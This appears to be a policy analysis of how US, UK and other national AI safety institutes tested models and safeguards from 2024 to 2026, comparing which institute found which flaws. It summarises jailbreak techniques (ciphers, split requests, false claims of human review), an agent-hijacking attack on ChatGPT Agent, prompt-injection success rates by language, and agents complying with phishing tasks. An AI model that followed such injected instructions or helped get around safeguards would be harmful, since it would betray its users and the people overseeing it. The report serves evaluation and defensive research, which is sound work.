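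o1 was no better than the best earlier models at AI development in either institute's tests. US AISI gave it 48%, against 49% for the best comparison model, and UK AISI recorded a success rate of 2% for both o1 and the new Sonnet on its much harder machine-learning tasks. The British also found o1 well behind the new Sonnet in software engineering, at 50% against 67%, though its trouble with tools may have contributed.

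UK AISI's staff also read transcripts of the new Sonnet's work. On a task that involved removing duplicates from a large dataset, it tried more approaches than the other models, but it often went straight to a plausible solution without first testing it on a small sample. A developer or a government can learn more about the model's weaknesses from this than from the score, although US AISI could have read its own transcripts in the same way.

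### Safeguards and biology

Both institutes got past the new Sonnet's protections. US AISI sent the model harmful requests using four jailbreaks, and had another AI model grade the answers' helpfulness from 1 to 5. With each jailbreak, at least half of the answers scored 4 or 5. Without a jailbreak, 98% scored 1. UK AISI used several sets of harmful requests, including a private set it developed with advice from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. UK AISI concluded that the protections would not reliably stop a determined attacker.

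The British result confirmed the American one, but the two tests overlapped. Two of the four jailbreaks in the American test came from UK AISI. Both institutes also took requests from the same three categories of HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. An unrepresentative set of requests could therefore have misled both.

US AISI would probably have reached its conclusion without British help, because the two jailbreaks that came from elsewhere also worked. The finding was also unsurprising. US AISI and UK AISI's public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, noted that both results were consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. When a weakness is this easy to find, testing by a second government increases confidence in the result but does little to help detect the weakness.

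UK AISI extended the finding to AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. A simple attack raised the share of harmful agent tasks that Sonnet complied with from 13% to 84%. Some jailbreaks get a model to answer but make its answers worse, so the institute also tested whether its main jailbreak had this effect. Sonnet's score on a set of difficult science questions hardly changed, from 60.6% without the jailbreak to 60.1% with it.

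Only the American findings on biology are public. The new Sonnet did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it was given software for handling DNA sequences. o1 came close to expert level on the same questions. It matched the experts on questions about cloning DNA when US AISI took its most common answer over 20 trials.

US AISI also found a weakness in its own method without another government pointing it out. A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question correctly by eliminating the wrong choices, so for o1 the institute rewrote five groups of questions to require a free-form answer. Scores were generally lower, although many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one.

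UK AISI withheld its biology findings for both models. Secrecy can be sensible here, because a detailed account of what a model can do might help someone misuse it. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether UK AISI found a danger that US AISI had missed. US AISI could have missed one because it tested practical research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons. The public record may therefore understate what the second institute added in the area where the stakes are highest.

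### Kimi K3 and the pooled results

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. China is the host state in this case, so UK AISI and CAISI were both foreign testers. On 23 July they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered only hacking, and they updated the page on 12 August.

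One test used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, the strongest openly available model at hacking in June, scored 24%. Kimi K3's score reflects partial progress, because it did not produce a full exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, for any of the flaws. The leading models produced full exploits for 20 of them on average.

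The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best models had done so in six and seven out of ten.

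One success in ten attempts proves that Kimi K3 could carry out the attack, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. As TechInformed observed, the result does not show how reliably the model could attack real corporate networks. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model started with access to it and was not penalized for actions that would normally set off alerts.

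Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests. The tests did not compare its safeguards with those of American models, because the institutes had switched off the American models' system-level protections.

Unlike the 2024 reports, the Kimi K3 assessment attributes the tests and findings to "UK AISI / CAISI" together, but other publications from the same month give some clues about who did what. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used the same simulated network and computing limit, and GLM-5.2 also stopped at step 11, so UK AISI probably ran that part of the joint assessment. The joint page also has a chart that combines several benchmarks into one measure of hacking ability over time. CAISI's separate assessment of GLM-5.2 (NIST, 2026) has a chart with the same unusual scale, on which 400 points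 means ten times better odds of solving a task. The ExploitBench charts are also credited to CAISI, which suggests that it ran or at least analysed that test.

The Kimi K3 assessment may be a good example of two testers using different methods, though the division of labour is an inference and either institute may have helped with both tests. The model failed to produce a single full exploit on ExploitBench, but the network simulation showed that it could carry out a long attack on a weakly defended system. Someone who saw only the ExploitBench results might have thought it posed little danger. In both tests, Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 and well behind the leading American models.

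Pooling lets two governments publish quickly with a single message, and a British name may make an American finding about a Chinese rival more credible abroad. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the second institute changed the conclusion.

Separate reports make it easier to see what each institute contributed. UK AISI published only hacking results for GLM-5.2, while CAISI also tested the model's protections and found that they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. CAISI estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. UK AISI found it comparable on short hacking tasks to a model released five months earlier. Both figures can be right, because CAISI's covers overall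 ability and UK AISI's covers only hacking. A single pooled figure would have kept readers from seeing this difference and asking about it.

### Who found what

The table sorts the main findings by whether one institute made them, both did, or the public record leaves it unclear.

| Model | Finding | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| New Sonnet | Jailbreaks get past its protections | Confirmed by both, using some of the same material |
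| New Sonnet | A simple attack also works on it as an agent | Found by one (UK) |
| New Sonnet | It solves easy hacking tasks and fails most harder ones | Confirmed by both |
| New Sonnet | Human help did not rescue three failed hacking tasks | Found by one (UK) |
| New Sonnet | It is better than earlier models at general reasoning | Found by one (UK) |
| New Sonnet | It is better than earlier models at hacking or AI development | Cannot be told: differences too small |
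| o1 | It solves three cryptography tasks that other models fail | Found by one (US) |
| o1 | It is better than earlier models at hacking overall | Cannot be told: results conflict |
| o1 | It is no better than the best earlier models at AI development | Confirmed by both |
| o1 | It is worse than the new Sonnet at software engineering | Found by one (UK), possibly because of tool faults |
| o1-preview | It can advise attackers on avoiding security alerts | Found by one (UK) |
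| New Sonnet and o1 | They are near or above expert level on some biology questions | Cannot be told: only the US published |
| Kimi K3 | It is better than GLM-5.2 at hacking but behind the leading models | Cannot be told: results pooled |
| Kimi K3 | It produced no full exploits on ExploitBench | Cannot be told: probably US |
| Kimi K3 | It can complete a simulated network attack | Cannot be told: probably UK |
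| Kimi K3 | Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks | Cannot be told: results pooled |

Most of the findings that came from only one institute were on subjects that the other had not tested in the same way. For example, only the UK institute tested whether Sonnet would succeed with human help, and it found that Sonnet did not. These findings therefore show the value of a wider range of methods more than the value of a second government. US AISI could have written its own private hacking tasks or had people work alongside the model, but it had limited time and money, and its partner had already built these tests and could supply them at once.

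None of the published findings depended on a distinctly British interest or on Britain's willingness to report something the US government would rather have kept quiet. The tests covered dangers that both governments already worried about, and both institutes approved the joint reports. Joint publication may even hide disagreements over what to report, since the partners have to agree on the text.

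These three assessments are also a small sample of the models that UK AISI has tested. They are the only joint US-UK tests of particular models that UK AISI listed among its publications up to late October 2026, with none between December 2024 and July 2026. The two institutes worked on company safeguards in 2025, but UK AISI published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on its own. There may have been other joint tests that neither government announced.

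The institutes could provide much better evidence with little extra work if their joint reports stated which institute found each danger and whether the other had looked for it. Where dangers are too sensitive to describe, the institutes could still publish how many each found and how many both found, which would let outsiders apply the overlap method.

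## What flaws did US and UK testers each find in company safeguards?

The closest thing to a record of what each institute found is a developer's account, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), which covers a summer of tests by both. CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses websites, runs code and completes tasks for its user. UK AISI filed more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's protections against biological misuse.

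### How CAISI took over ChatGPT Agent

Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's team learn how the system was built, and the team attacked the product after its release in July 2025. The team included specialists in cybersecurity and in the security of AI agents. They found two software flaws but, according to OpenAI, at first thought that the company's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* instead attributes this misjudgement to OpenAI's engineers.

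The team then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads so that it obeys the attacker instead of its user. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

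The attack required expertise in both conventional security and agent hijacking. A conventional security tester might have found the two flaws and dismissed them, as CAISI nearly did, while a specialist in hijacking agents might never have looked for them.

CAISI also found two flaws that earlier testers had apparently missed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which describes the company's safety tests of the product, reports that several cybersecurity organisations and OpenAI's own staff had already checked whether planted instructions could make the agent leak data. OpenAI called the flaws CAISI found novel, and they were in a product that people were already using. This is good evidence that a government can add to a company's own testing. But CAISI is the host state's institute, so its findings don't show that a foreign government is needed too.

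### What UK AISI found in the biological safeguards

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It was looking for universal jailbreaks that could get past all of the safeguards. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and bans users who keep asking for dangerous help. A fast classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, also picks out conversations about biology and passes them to a slower monitoring model, which decides whether to block the content.

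OpenAI gave UK AISI unusually deep access. The testers could use unreleased versions of the safeguards and models with some protections removed. They could also read OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse and the monitoring model's reasoning, which helped them work out why an attack had failed. OpenAI turned off its system for banning accounts, and it turned off individual protections so that the testers could examine the others separately. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI reported weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and UK AISI attacked them again.

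Some reports described settings that let harmful material into or out of the product without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed the product's configuration. UK AISI also found universal jailbreaks against the monitors, by hand and with automated methods, which OpenAI used to measure and improve the monitors. Other reports led OpenAI to fix problems in how it enforced its policies.

UK AISI judged that the safeguards became much stronger over the summer. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

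The numbers of flaws that American and British testers found are hard to compare, partly because a report may describe one flaw or several. Real attackers would also have struggled to find some of the British flaws without the institute's special access, whereas CAISI's attack worked on the released product. Two flaws of that kind could matter more to users than a dozen weaknesses in a prototype.

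### Why separate credit isn't proof

OpenAI's account is still the clearest public sign that a second institute finds additional flaws. Each institute found real flaws, the two lists do not overlap, and OpenAI changed its products in response. If only one institute had taken part, OpenAI might have learned of the flaws the other found later or not at all.

However, the institutes were mainly looking for different flaws. CAISI tested whether an outsider could take over a user's agent, and UK AISI tested whether a user could get help with a biological weapon. Two testers with separate assignments will report different flaws even if each could have found all of the other's. The case shows the benefit of dividing the work, but it doesn't show that either institute would have missed what the other found, and a larger CAISI might have done both jobs.

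CAISI's and UK AISI's work overlapped on biological safeguards. According to OpenAI's system card, both institutes had early access to prototypes and tested these safeguards with requests that OpenAI supplied. Four rounds of testing and repair uncovered seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. It is unclear from the card whether CAISI found any of the seven, but OpenAI went on to praise only UK AISI's investigations.

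Only UK AISI received the monitors' reasoning and OpenAI's policy text, and OpenAI did not publish how long either institute spent on the task. The seven attacks are therefore weaker evidence that a British tester catches things an American one misses than they would be if CAISI had searched just as hard and found none of them. The seven may also be among the dozen or more reports OpenAI described in September, so adding the two figures could count some finds twice.

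OpenAI also had an interest in how the collaboration was presented. It listed "increasing adoption of AI" among the benefits, and a government's involvement is good publicity for a product's safety. The institutes had reasons to welcome the publicity too, since it showed that their work was useful. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives no findings of its own and refers readers to the companies' accounts.

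The flaws OpenAI disclosed are credible, because a company gains little by inventing a way to hijack its own product. But OpenAI chose what to disclose and had good security reasons to leave out anything it had not yet fixed, so its account may omit some flaws the testers found and make its response look more complete than it was.

### Anthropic's shared credit

Anthropic published its account on the same day as OpenAI. Its tests could have provided a better comparison because both institutes attacked the same protections, the Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic uses to detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. But Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits its several findings to "government red-teamers" without saying which institute made them.

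The testers found that false claims of human review could get harmful material past early versions of the classifiers. They also disguised requests with ciphers or broke them into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because fixing that attack alone would not have stopped similar ones. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

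Anthropic's account is consistent with one institute having found all of these flaws, each having found about half, or both having found the same ones separately. The second institute's value would be very different in each case.

Anthropic's help may also have led both institutes to look for flaws in the same places. It gave them details of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities and live scores from the classifiers. Anthropic says this let the testers focus on valuable targets instead of "searching blindly".

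### What the companies could publish

A company could make these cases much more informative without describing any attack. It would need to publish four things:

- **Finds per institute.** The count should include flaws the company has not fixed, and should say whether its own staff already knew about them.
- **Overlap.** The overlap method needs the number of flaws that both institutes found before seeing each other's results.
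- **Severity.** A jailbreak that works on one question is less serious than one that works on hundreds and leaves the model's skills intact.
- **Hours.** If one institute found ten jailbreaks in 1,000 hours and the other found two in 100, the second would have found twice as many per hour.

OpenAI already assesses jailbreaks of its 2026 models by how much forbidden behaviour they unlock and how much of the model's ability remains. It has also published the hours that one private tester spent on ChatGPT Agent. It could publish the hours that government testers spend too, perhaps after a delay if the numbers might encourage attackers.

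The company should also state what access each tester had. Otherwise readers could mistake the advantage of seeing a monitor's reasoning for greater skill.

### Safeguard tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking in spring 2026. After six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak that got the model to give forbidden help on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked.

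UK AISI later tested GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released more widely in July. It found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Some allowed long tasks such as finding security flaws and writing code to exploit them, and they did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but UK AISI expected more testing to reveal similar ones.

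These results are less encouraging than the British view of the biological safeguards in 2025. They don't show that safeguards had become weaker, because they concern hacking, a different field in which much of the work is legitimate. Blocking every request to find security flaws would also block the people who repair them. UK AISI also had access to the monitor's reasoning and the exact policy wording, which ordinary attackers lack.

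CAISI also tested GPT-5.5, but OpenAI credits it only with testing the model's capabilities. CAISI worked with other parts of the US government to examine whether the model could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security. It found no broad increase in ability over a version of GPT-5 trained to answer without refusing. The model beat earlier GPT models in CAISI's automated hacking tests, but experts who questioned it directly about hacking saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex.

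The British hacking results are more concerning. GPT-5.5 completed UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, and GPT-5.3-Codex had never completed it. Both assessments could be right, because one success in ten is weak evidence of a large improvement, and a model that is slightly better at each step may finish a long attack much more often. Still, a government that read only the CAISI experts' view might have missed that the model could now complete the whole attack.

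All published government findings of safeguard flaws in these two models come from Britain. CAISI may have reported other flaws privately, or it may have left safeguard testing to UK AISI. If it left the testing to UK AISI, no government would have tested the safeguards without UK AISI. CAISI could also have helped with GPT-5.5 by checking the final safeguards after OpenAI fixed the configuration problem.

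### Does the extra tester have to be a government?

Private organisations test many of the same systems. The table compares their published safeguard results with those of governments, using the three system cards already mentioned and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| System | Government testers | Private testers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Seven universal attacks on biological safeguards; two software flaws | FAR.AI: three partial weaknesses in 40 hours. Sixteen experts with relevant PhDs: 16 submissions above OpenAI's risk thresholds |
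| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI: a universal jailbreak in six hours | Number of finds unpublished; OpenAI says it blocked all verified high-severity hacking jailbreaks |
| GPT-5.6 | UK AISI: universal jailbreaks in every round | Four organisations: number unpublished; OpenAI says it dealt with all before launch |
| GPT-6 Astra | None listed for safeguards | Four organisations: no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria |

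The governments' results look stronger, but their testers often had more time or better access. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent two weeks on ChatGPT Agent and got past some but not all of its layers of protection. UK AISI worked for months and could read the monitors' reasoning. FAR.AI still made the useful criticism that the system relied heavily on monitoring and could fail if an attacker defeated the monitor.

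The comparison is fairer for GPT-5.6, because the private testers could also read the monitor's reasoning and see live feedback from the classifiers. They had more than a month to test. But without a count of what they found, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether UK AISI found jailbreaks that all four organisations had missed.

A clean result from private testers can be hard to interpret, as it is for GPT-6 Astra. The four organisations found no jailbreak that met the criteria, but OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits. The card does not say whether these would have met the same criteria. OpenAI's staff could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, whereas the card describes the outside testers' access mainly as feedback on what the safeguards had blocked. OpenAI's other tests suggest that the safeguards may have improved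 a great deal, but a round of attacks by UK AISI with the access it had to GPT-5.6 would have been a harder test.

Private organisations can also measure capabilities. Irregular, a security company, found that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 26% of attempts at Irregular's long hacking tasks, and GPT-5.4 in 9%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off and published the results in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. A developer that wants different methods can therefore get them without involving another government.

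A private tester may be reluctant to criticise a developer that it hopes to work with again. OpenAI describes long-standing relationships with its private testers, which help them learn its systems but also give them future work to lose. UK AISI also depends on developers' goodwill, though not on their fees. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 included UK AISI's warning that more jailbreaks would follow, so the institute can evidently report some bad news despite this dependence.

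UK AISI can also publish separately. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of the company's internal coding work. On 28 September, AISI published a less reassuring finding about Astra's supply-chain attacks in simulations. Customers would want to know both results, because a model that behaves better in ordinary work can still behave worse in one dangerous situation.

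Private testers with special access can also raise serious concerns in public. SecureBio, which published separately on GPT-5.6 Sol, also tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, again with the biological content filters off. The models consistently recognised high-risk requests and declined to give practical detail, but SecureBio had not systematically checked whether jailbreaks could get round this. It concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern for biosecurity, and OpenAI included that conclusion in its system card.

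Governments' access to secret information is a better argument for having them test models. Anthropic says governments bring expertise in intelligence analysis and threat modelling, the study of who might attack and how. An official who knows which step has held back a hostile state's weapons programme can check whether a model helps with that step. A private biologist might not know that the step matters, and a government may be unable to tell them.

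None of the published safeguard flaws clearly required classified knowledge to find. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined two skills that private firms also have, and OpenAI supplied the malicious requests for UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5. Flaws found using secrets would probably stay secret, so their absence from the public record is weak evidence that they don't exist. But CAISI already lets the United States use its classified knowledge in tests. A second government adds to this only if it knows about threats that the Americans don't, or is willing to test for ones they have neglected.

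## What did exercises with many countries show about languages and testing errors?

The International Network published results from three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The exercises showed more about testing methods than about dangerous models. The organisers wanted to learn how to test together, and they relied mostly on public test questions and on models that anyone could download.

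The exercises found dangers in models and also errors in the testers' measurements, such as a program that marks right answers wrong. These errors matter because they can hide dangers. But a careful colleague in the same office can also catch them, so finding them is weaker evidence for involving another government.

### Three institutes and one mathematics test

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes this pilot. One test, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics word problems. Although all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, Singapore's score was about 5 percentage points below Britain's and more than 6 below America's.

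The institutes exchanged code and output records and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap in scores to differences in how their software extracted answers and how long those answers could be. A model that reasons step by step writes several sentences before the final number that the scoring program has to find. If the program extracts the wrong text, or the length limit cuts the model off too early, a correct solution counts as a failure. After the fix, Singapore's score was almost the same as the American one.

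| Institute | Mathematics, first score | Mathematics, after comparing code | Reading | Prompting in the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

An institute working alone might not have noticed the software fault, because 89.9% is a believable score. Singapore had a reason to look for one because it could compare that score with two others produced with different code.

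Singapore could also have found the error by reading the transcripts of failed answers or by comparing its score with published ones. But an institute that runs a secret hacking test on an unreleased model has no published scores to compare with its own, so a second institute's run may be the only outside check. A similar error could also matter more in such a test, because a program that missed successful attacks would make a dangerous model look harmless.

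The reading test, SQuAD2.0, includes questions that the accompanying passage does not answer, to see whether the model will invent an answer. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine two measures of accuracy. The American institute's score was 9.4 points higher than the British institute's, but neither had made a mistake. The American institute had spent extra time tailoring its instructions to the test, while the British institute had used basic ones.

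That gap is wider than many of the differences between models in the US-UK tests of the same period. A reader who saw only one institute's score would not know how much the score depended on the prompt. However, a single institute could also try three prompts and publish all the results. The Network's members found that reporting a range of scores described the model more fully.

The American institute also ran a knowledge test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had supplied examples of step-by-step reasoning only in English, which may have widened the gap. When discussing the results, Network members suggested that native speakers could help provide examples in every language.

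### What native speakers noticed

The second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, tested whether models' safeguards worked in ten languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, copyright and attempts to override a model's instructions. Singapore tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with these prompts. Another AI model graded the answers, and native speakers from the participating institutes checked the grades.

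According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the automated results looked fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers found discrepancies, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

The full figures in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) do not fit this explanation neatly. The grader disagreed with people most often in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). The rate for Farsi (8.9%) was only slightly higher than for French (8.3%), a language with plenty of training data.

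A disagreement rate can also make a grader look better than it is. On one set of Japanese prompts, people judged 111 of 800 answers unacceptable, but the grader passed 59 of those, more than half. It never rejected an answer that people accepted. Most of the other disagreements were about whether a safe answer counted as a refusal, which matters less.

The grader's most common mistake was to mark an answer as safe because the model had warned that something was illegal or unethical, even though the model then explained how to do it. In one case, a user had a named man's hair and asked about testing its DNA. The model mentioned legal considerations but also gave practical advice. The grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it.

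Some errors were easier to spot for people who knew the language or culture. In Farsi, a model refused to reveal defence secrets but recommended sharing such information through messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers. The grader passed this response. It also tended to overlook Farsi refusals, which often come after an explanation instead of at the start.

The human grades were not perfectly reliable either. South Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they looked again. According to the Japanese team, reviewers could see the automated grade while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

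### Did other languages reveal dangerous behaviour?

In some cases, attacks worked more often in another language than in English, so a government that tested only in English would have underestimated how vulnerable the models were. The Japanese institute tested prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model text meant to override its earlier instructions. These attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. South Korea found 98 cases where an attack worked only in Korean and 29 where it worked only in English.

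But both models protected privacy less well in English than in several other languages. Vij and colleagues report that both did better in French than in English on one set of privacy questions, but worse on prompt injection. Overall, results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of those in English.

The third exercise tested agents that used software tools, after earlier ones had tested conversations. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) dates the exercise's publication to July 2025, and the full report appeared on a research site in January 2026. All ten members of the Network except the United States took part.

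*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of fraud and data leaks in nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. Others were innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. In a third group, the request was innocent but a careless agent could still cause harm, for example by posting a message that contained a password. The tools were simulated, so the tests could not harm anyone.

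Model A, a large closed model, behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average across the languages. Model B, a smaller open model, did so in about 23%. An agent could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or by being unable to use the tools, so these rates do not measure safety alone.

Model A did best in English, at 57%. Model B scored 24% in English and 35% in French. These results do not support a simple claim that testing in foreign languages reveals hidden danger.

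A model can also appear safe because it is less capable. Model B leaked less information in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team attributed this to the model's difficulty following malicious instructions in Farsi. The team expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they became better at the language.

In the clearest example of a hidden danger, the agent had to pose as a phone company's customer service and trick someone into entering a mobile-money PIN on a fake website. Both models refused in English but complied in Telugu. Kenya wrote the task, and the Canadian institute translated it into Telugu and graded the result.

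### Why the language comparisons are uncertain

Each model attempted 156 tasks once in each language. A measured rate of 46% on that many tasks has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so two languages could easily differ by 10 points through chance. Results for smaller groups of tasks are even less reliable. Only 13 fraud tasks contained a hidden instruction, so each one changed the rate by nearly 8 points. Repeating the tasks would have shown how often the same agent changed its behaviour from one attempt to the next.

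Comparing the languages task by task gives stronger evidence than comparing averages. South Korea did this for 239 pairs of results. The agent passed only in English in 50 pairs and only in Korean in 9. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the agents probably behaved less safely in Korean.

Differences between the graders could still explain some of the gaps between languages. The national teams reported different scores even for English. On 25 innocent tasks, Japan's team reported that Model B passed 28% and Australia's reported 12%, apparently for the same runs.

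Automated grading was less reliable for agents than it had been for conversations. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one automated judge's grades differed from human grades in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, with an average of about 23%. The other judge's grades differed in 23% to 41% of cases, with an average of about 28%. In most languages the judges were too lenient. One judge's output described an agent starting a harmful task but still labelled the result an outright refusal.

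Some national figures were even worse. Australia's team found that one judge disagreed with people on 65% of the Mandarin tasks about data leaks. The team blamed this partly on runs that people had marked as impossible to assess, which the main figures leave out.

These disagreements are testers' errors. Even without foreign partners, a government can discover that its automated judge is unreliable if it has people who can read the language and have time to check a sample.

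The later exercises also had much less of the duplication that had exposed Singapore's scoring error. Singapore ran the main tests for everyone, and the other institutes translated the tasks and graded the results. Japan and Australia repeated some of the runs in the second exercise, while France and South Korea tried variations in the third. Dividing the work let the Network cover more languages but left fewer independent checks on how Singapore had run the tests.

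### Would hired translators do as well?

The American and British institutes could probably do much of the language work themselves by hiring speakers. Canada's institute handled Telugu, Farsi and Cantonese in the second exercise, and Singapore's handled Hindi in the third, even though most people in those countries don't speak these languages.

Hiring several people for each language might give better results. In the second exercise, Canada relied on one native speaker each for Telugu and Farsi, and both warned that nobody had independently checked their judgements. Many of the translations were also machine output that a person had corrected.

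But the translators would need to understand the tests. In one Malay prompt, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it. The sentence was still good Malay, but it no longer tested whether the model would help with something dishonest.

Agent tests are harder to translate, because the translator also has to work with code. If a task uses the Telugu spelling of a name and the tool's database uses the English one, the agent may fail to find the person. A grader could then mistake an error caused by the translation for safe behaviour. The institutes had to translate about 130 tools per language and decide which parts of each a local programmer would leave in English.

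Judging whether a prompt is harmful can also require local knowledge that a good translator may not have. One prompt asked for help infringing the copyright of a poem by T. S. Eliot. Canada's reviewer pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016, so the request was harmless under Canadian law.

Foreign institutes have a stronger advantage in choosing what to test. Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks, some based on M-Pesa, a mobile payment service widely used there. An American team might not have thought of these tasks. It could hire a Kenyan fraud specialist, but only if it realised it needed one. None of the exercises compared institutes with hired experts, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

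### How much computing should a test allow?

The third exercise also included hacking tests, which the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran on two open models. The teams varied several settings, including the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that an agent could use on each attempt. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. One model had reached the lower limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder set of tasks, but it tended to repeat itself and made little use of the extra tokens.

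Seah and colleagues warned that more capable models might benefit from a higher limit, and UK AISI's 2026 finding that larger budgets change measured ability supports the warning. Two institutes that set different limits can therefore report different abilities for the same model without either making a mistake. If both use the same low limit, their scores will match, but both may underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do.

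Faulty tasks can also lower scores. The instructions for one hacking challenge named the file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search of the transcripts found signs of technical problems in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. A single institute can find such faults by reading its transcripts.

The report contains an error despite its many participants. In the detailed results, greater randomness in the output reduced one model's success and hardly affected the other's. The list of key findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI repeated the error in its summary.

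### What the Network agreed in 2026

The Network has since tried to turn these lessons into common practice. CAISI hosted a meeting of the Network's members in San Diego in December 2025, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The United States had missed the third exercise but remained a member.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight areas of agreement that the members published in February 2026. They agreed that testers should explain their methods, report uncertainty, check their results for faults and consider different languages and cultures. They left five questions open, including which tests to prioritise when money is short and how much to reveal about methods that could help an attacker.

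In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published more detailed guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends checking automated judges against human judges on a representative sample, running each question several times and recording the settings. It also recommends starting with small trial runs and investigating any large gap between the results and published scores. Much of this would help a single institute catch the errors that appeared in the joint exercises.

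An institute that follows this advice needs a foreign partner less for finding ordinary mistakes, but it may still need one for tests that it cannot publish. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's institute, suggests that testers could share jailbreak methods securely with other members of the Network but not with the public. It also proposes keeping some test questions secret, as UK AISI did with many of its hacking challenges in 2024.

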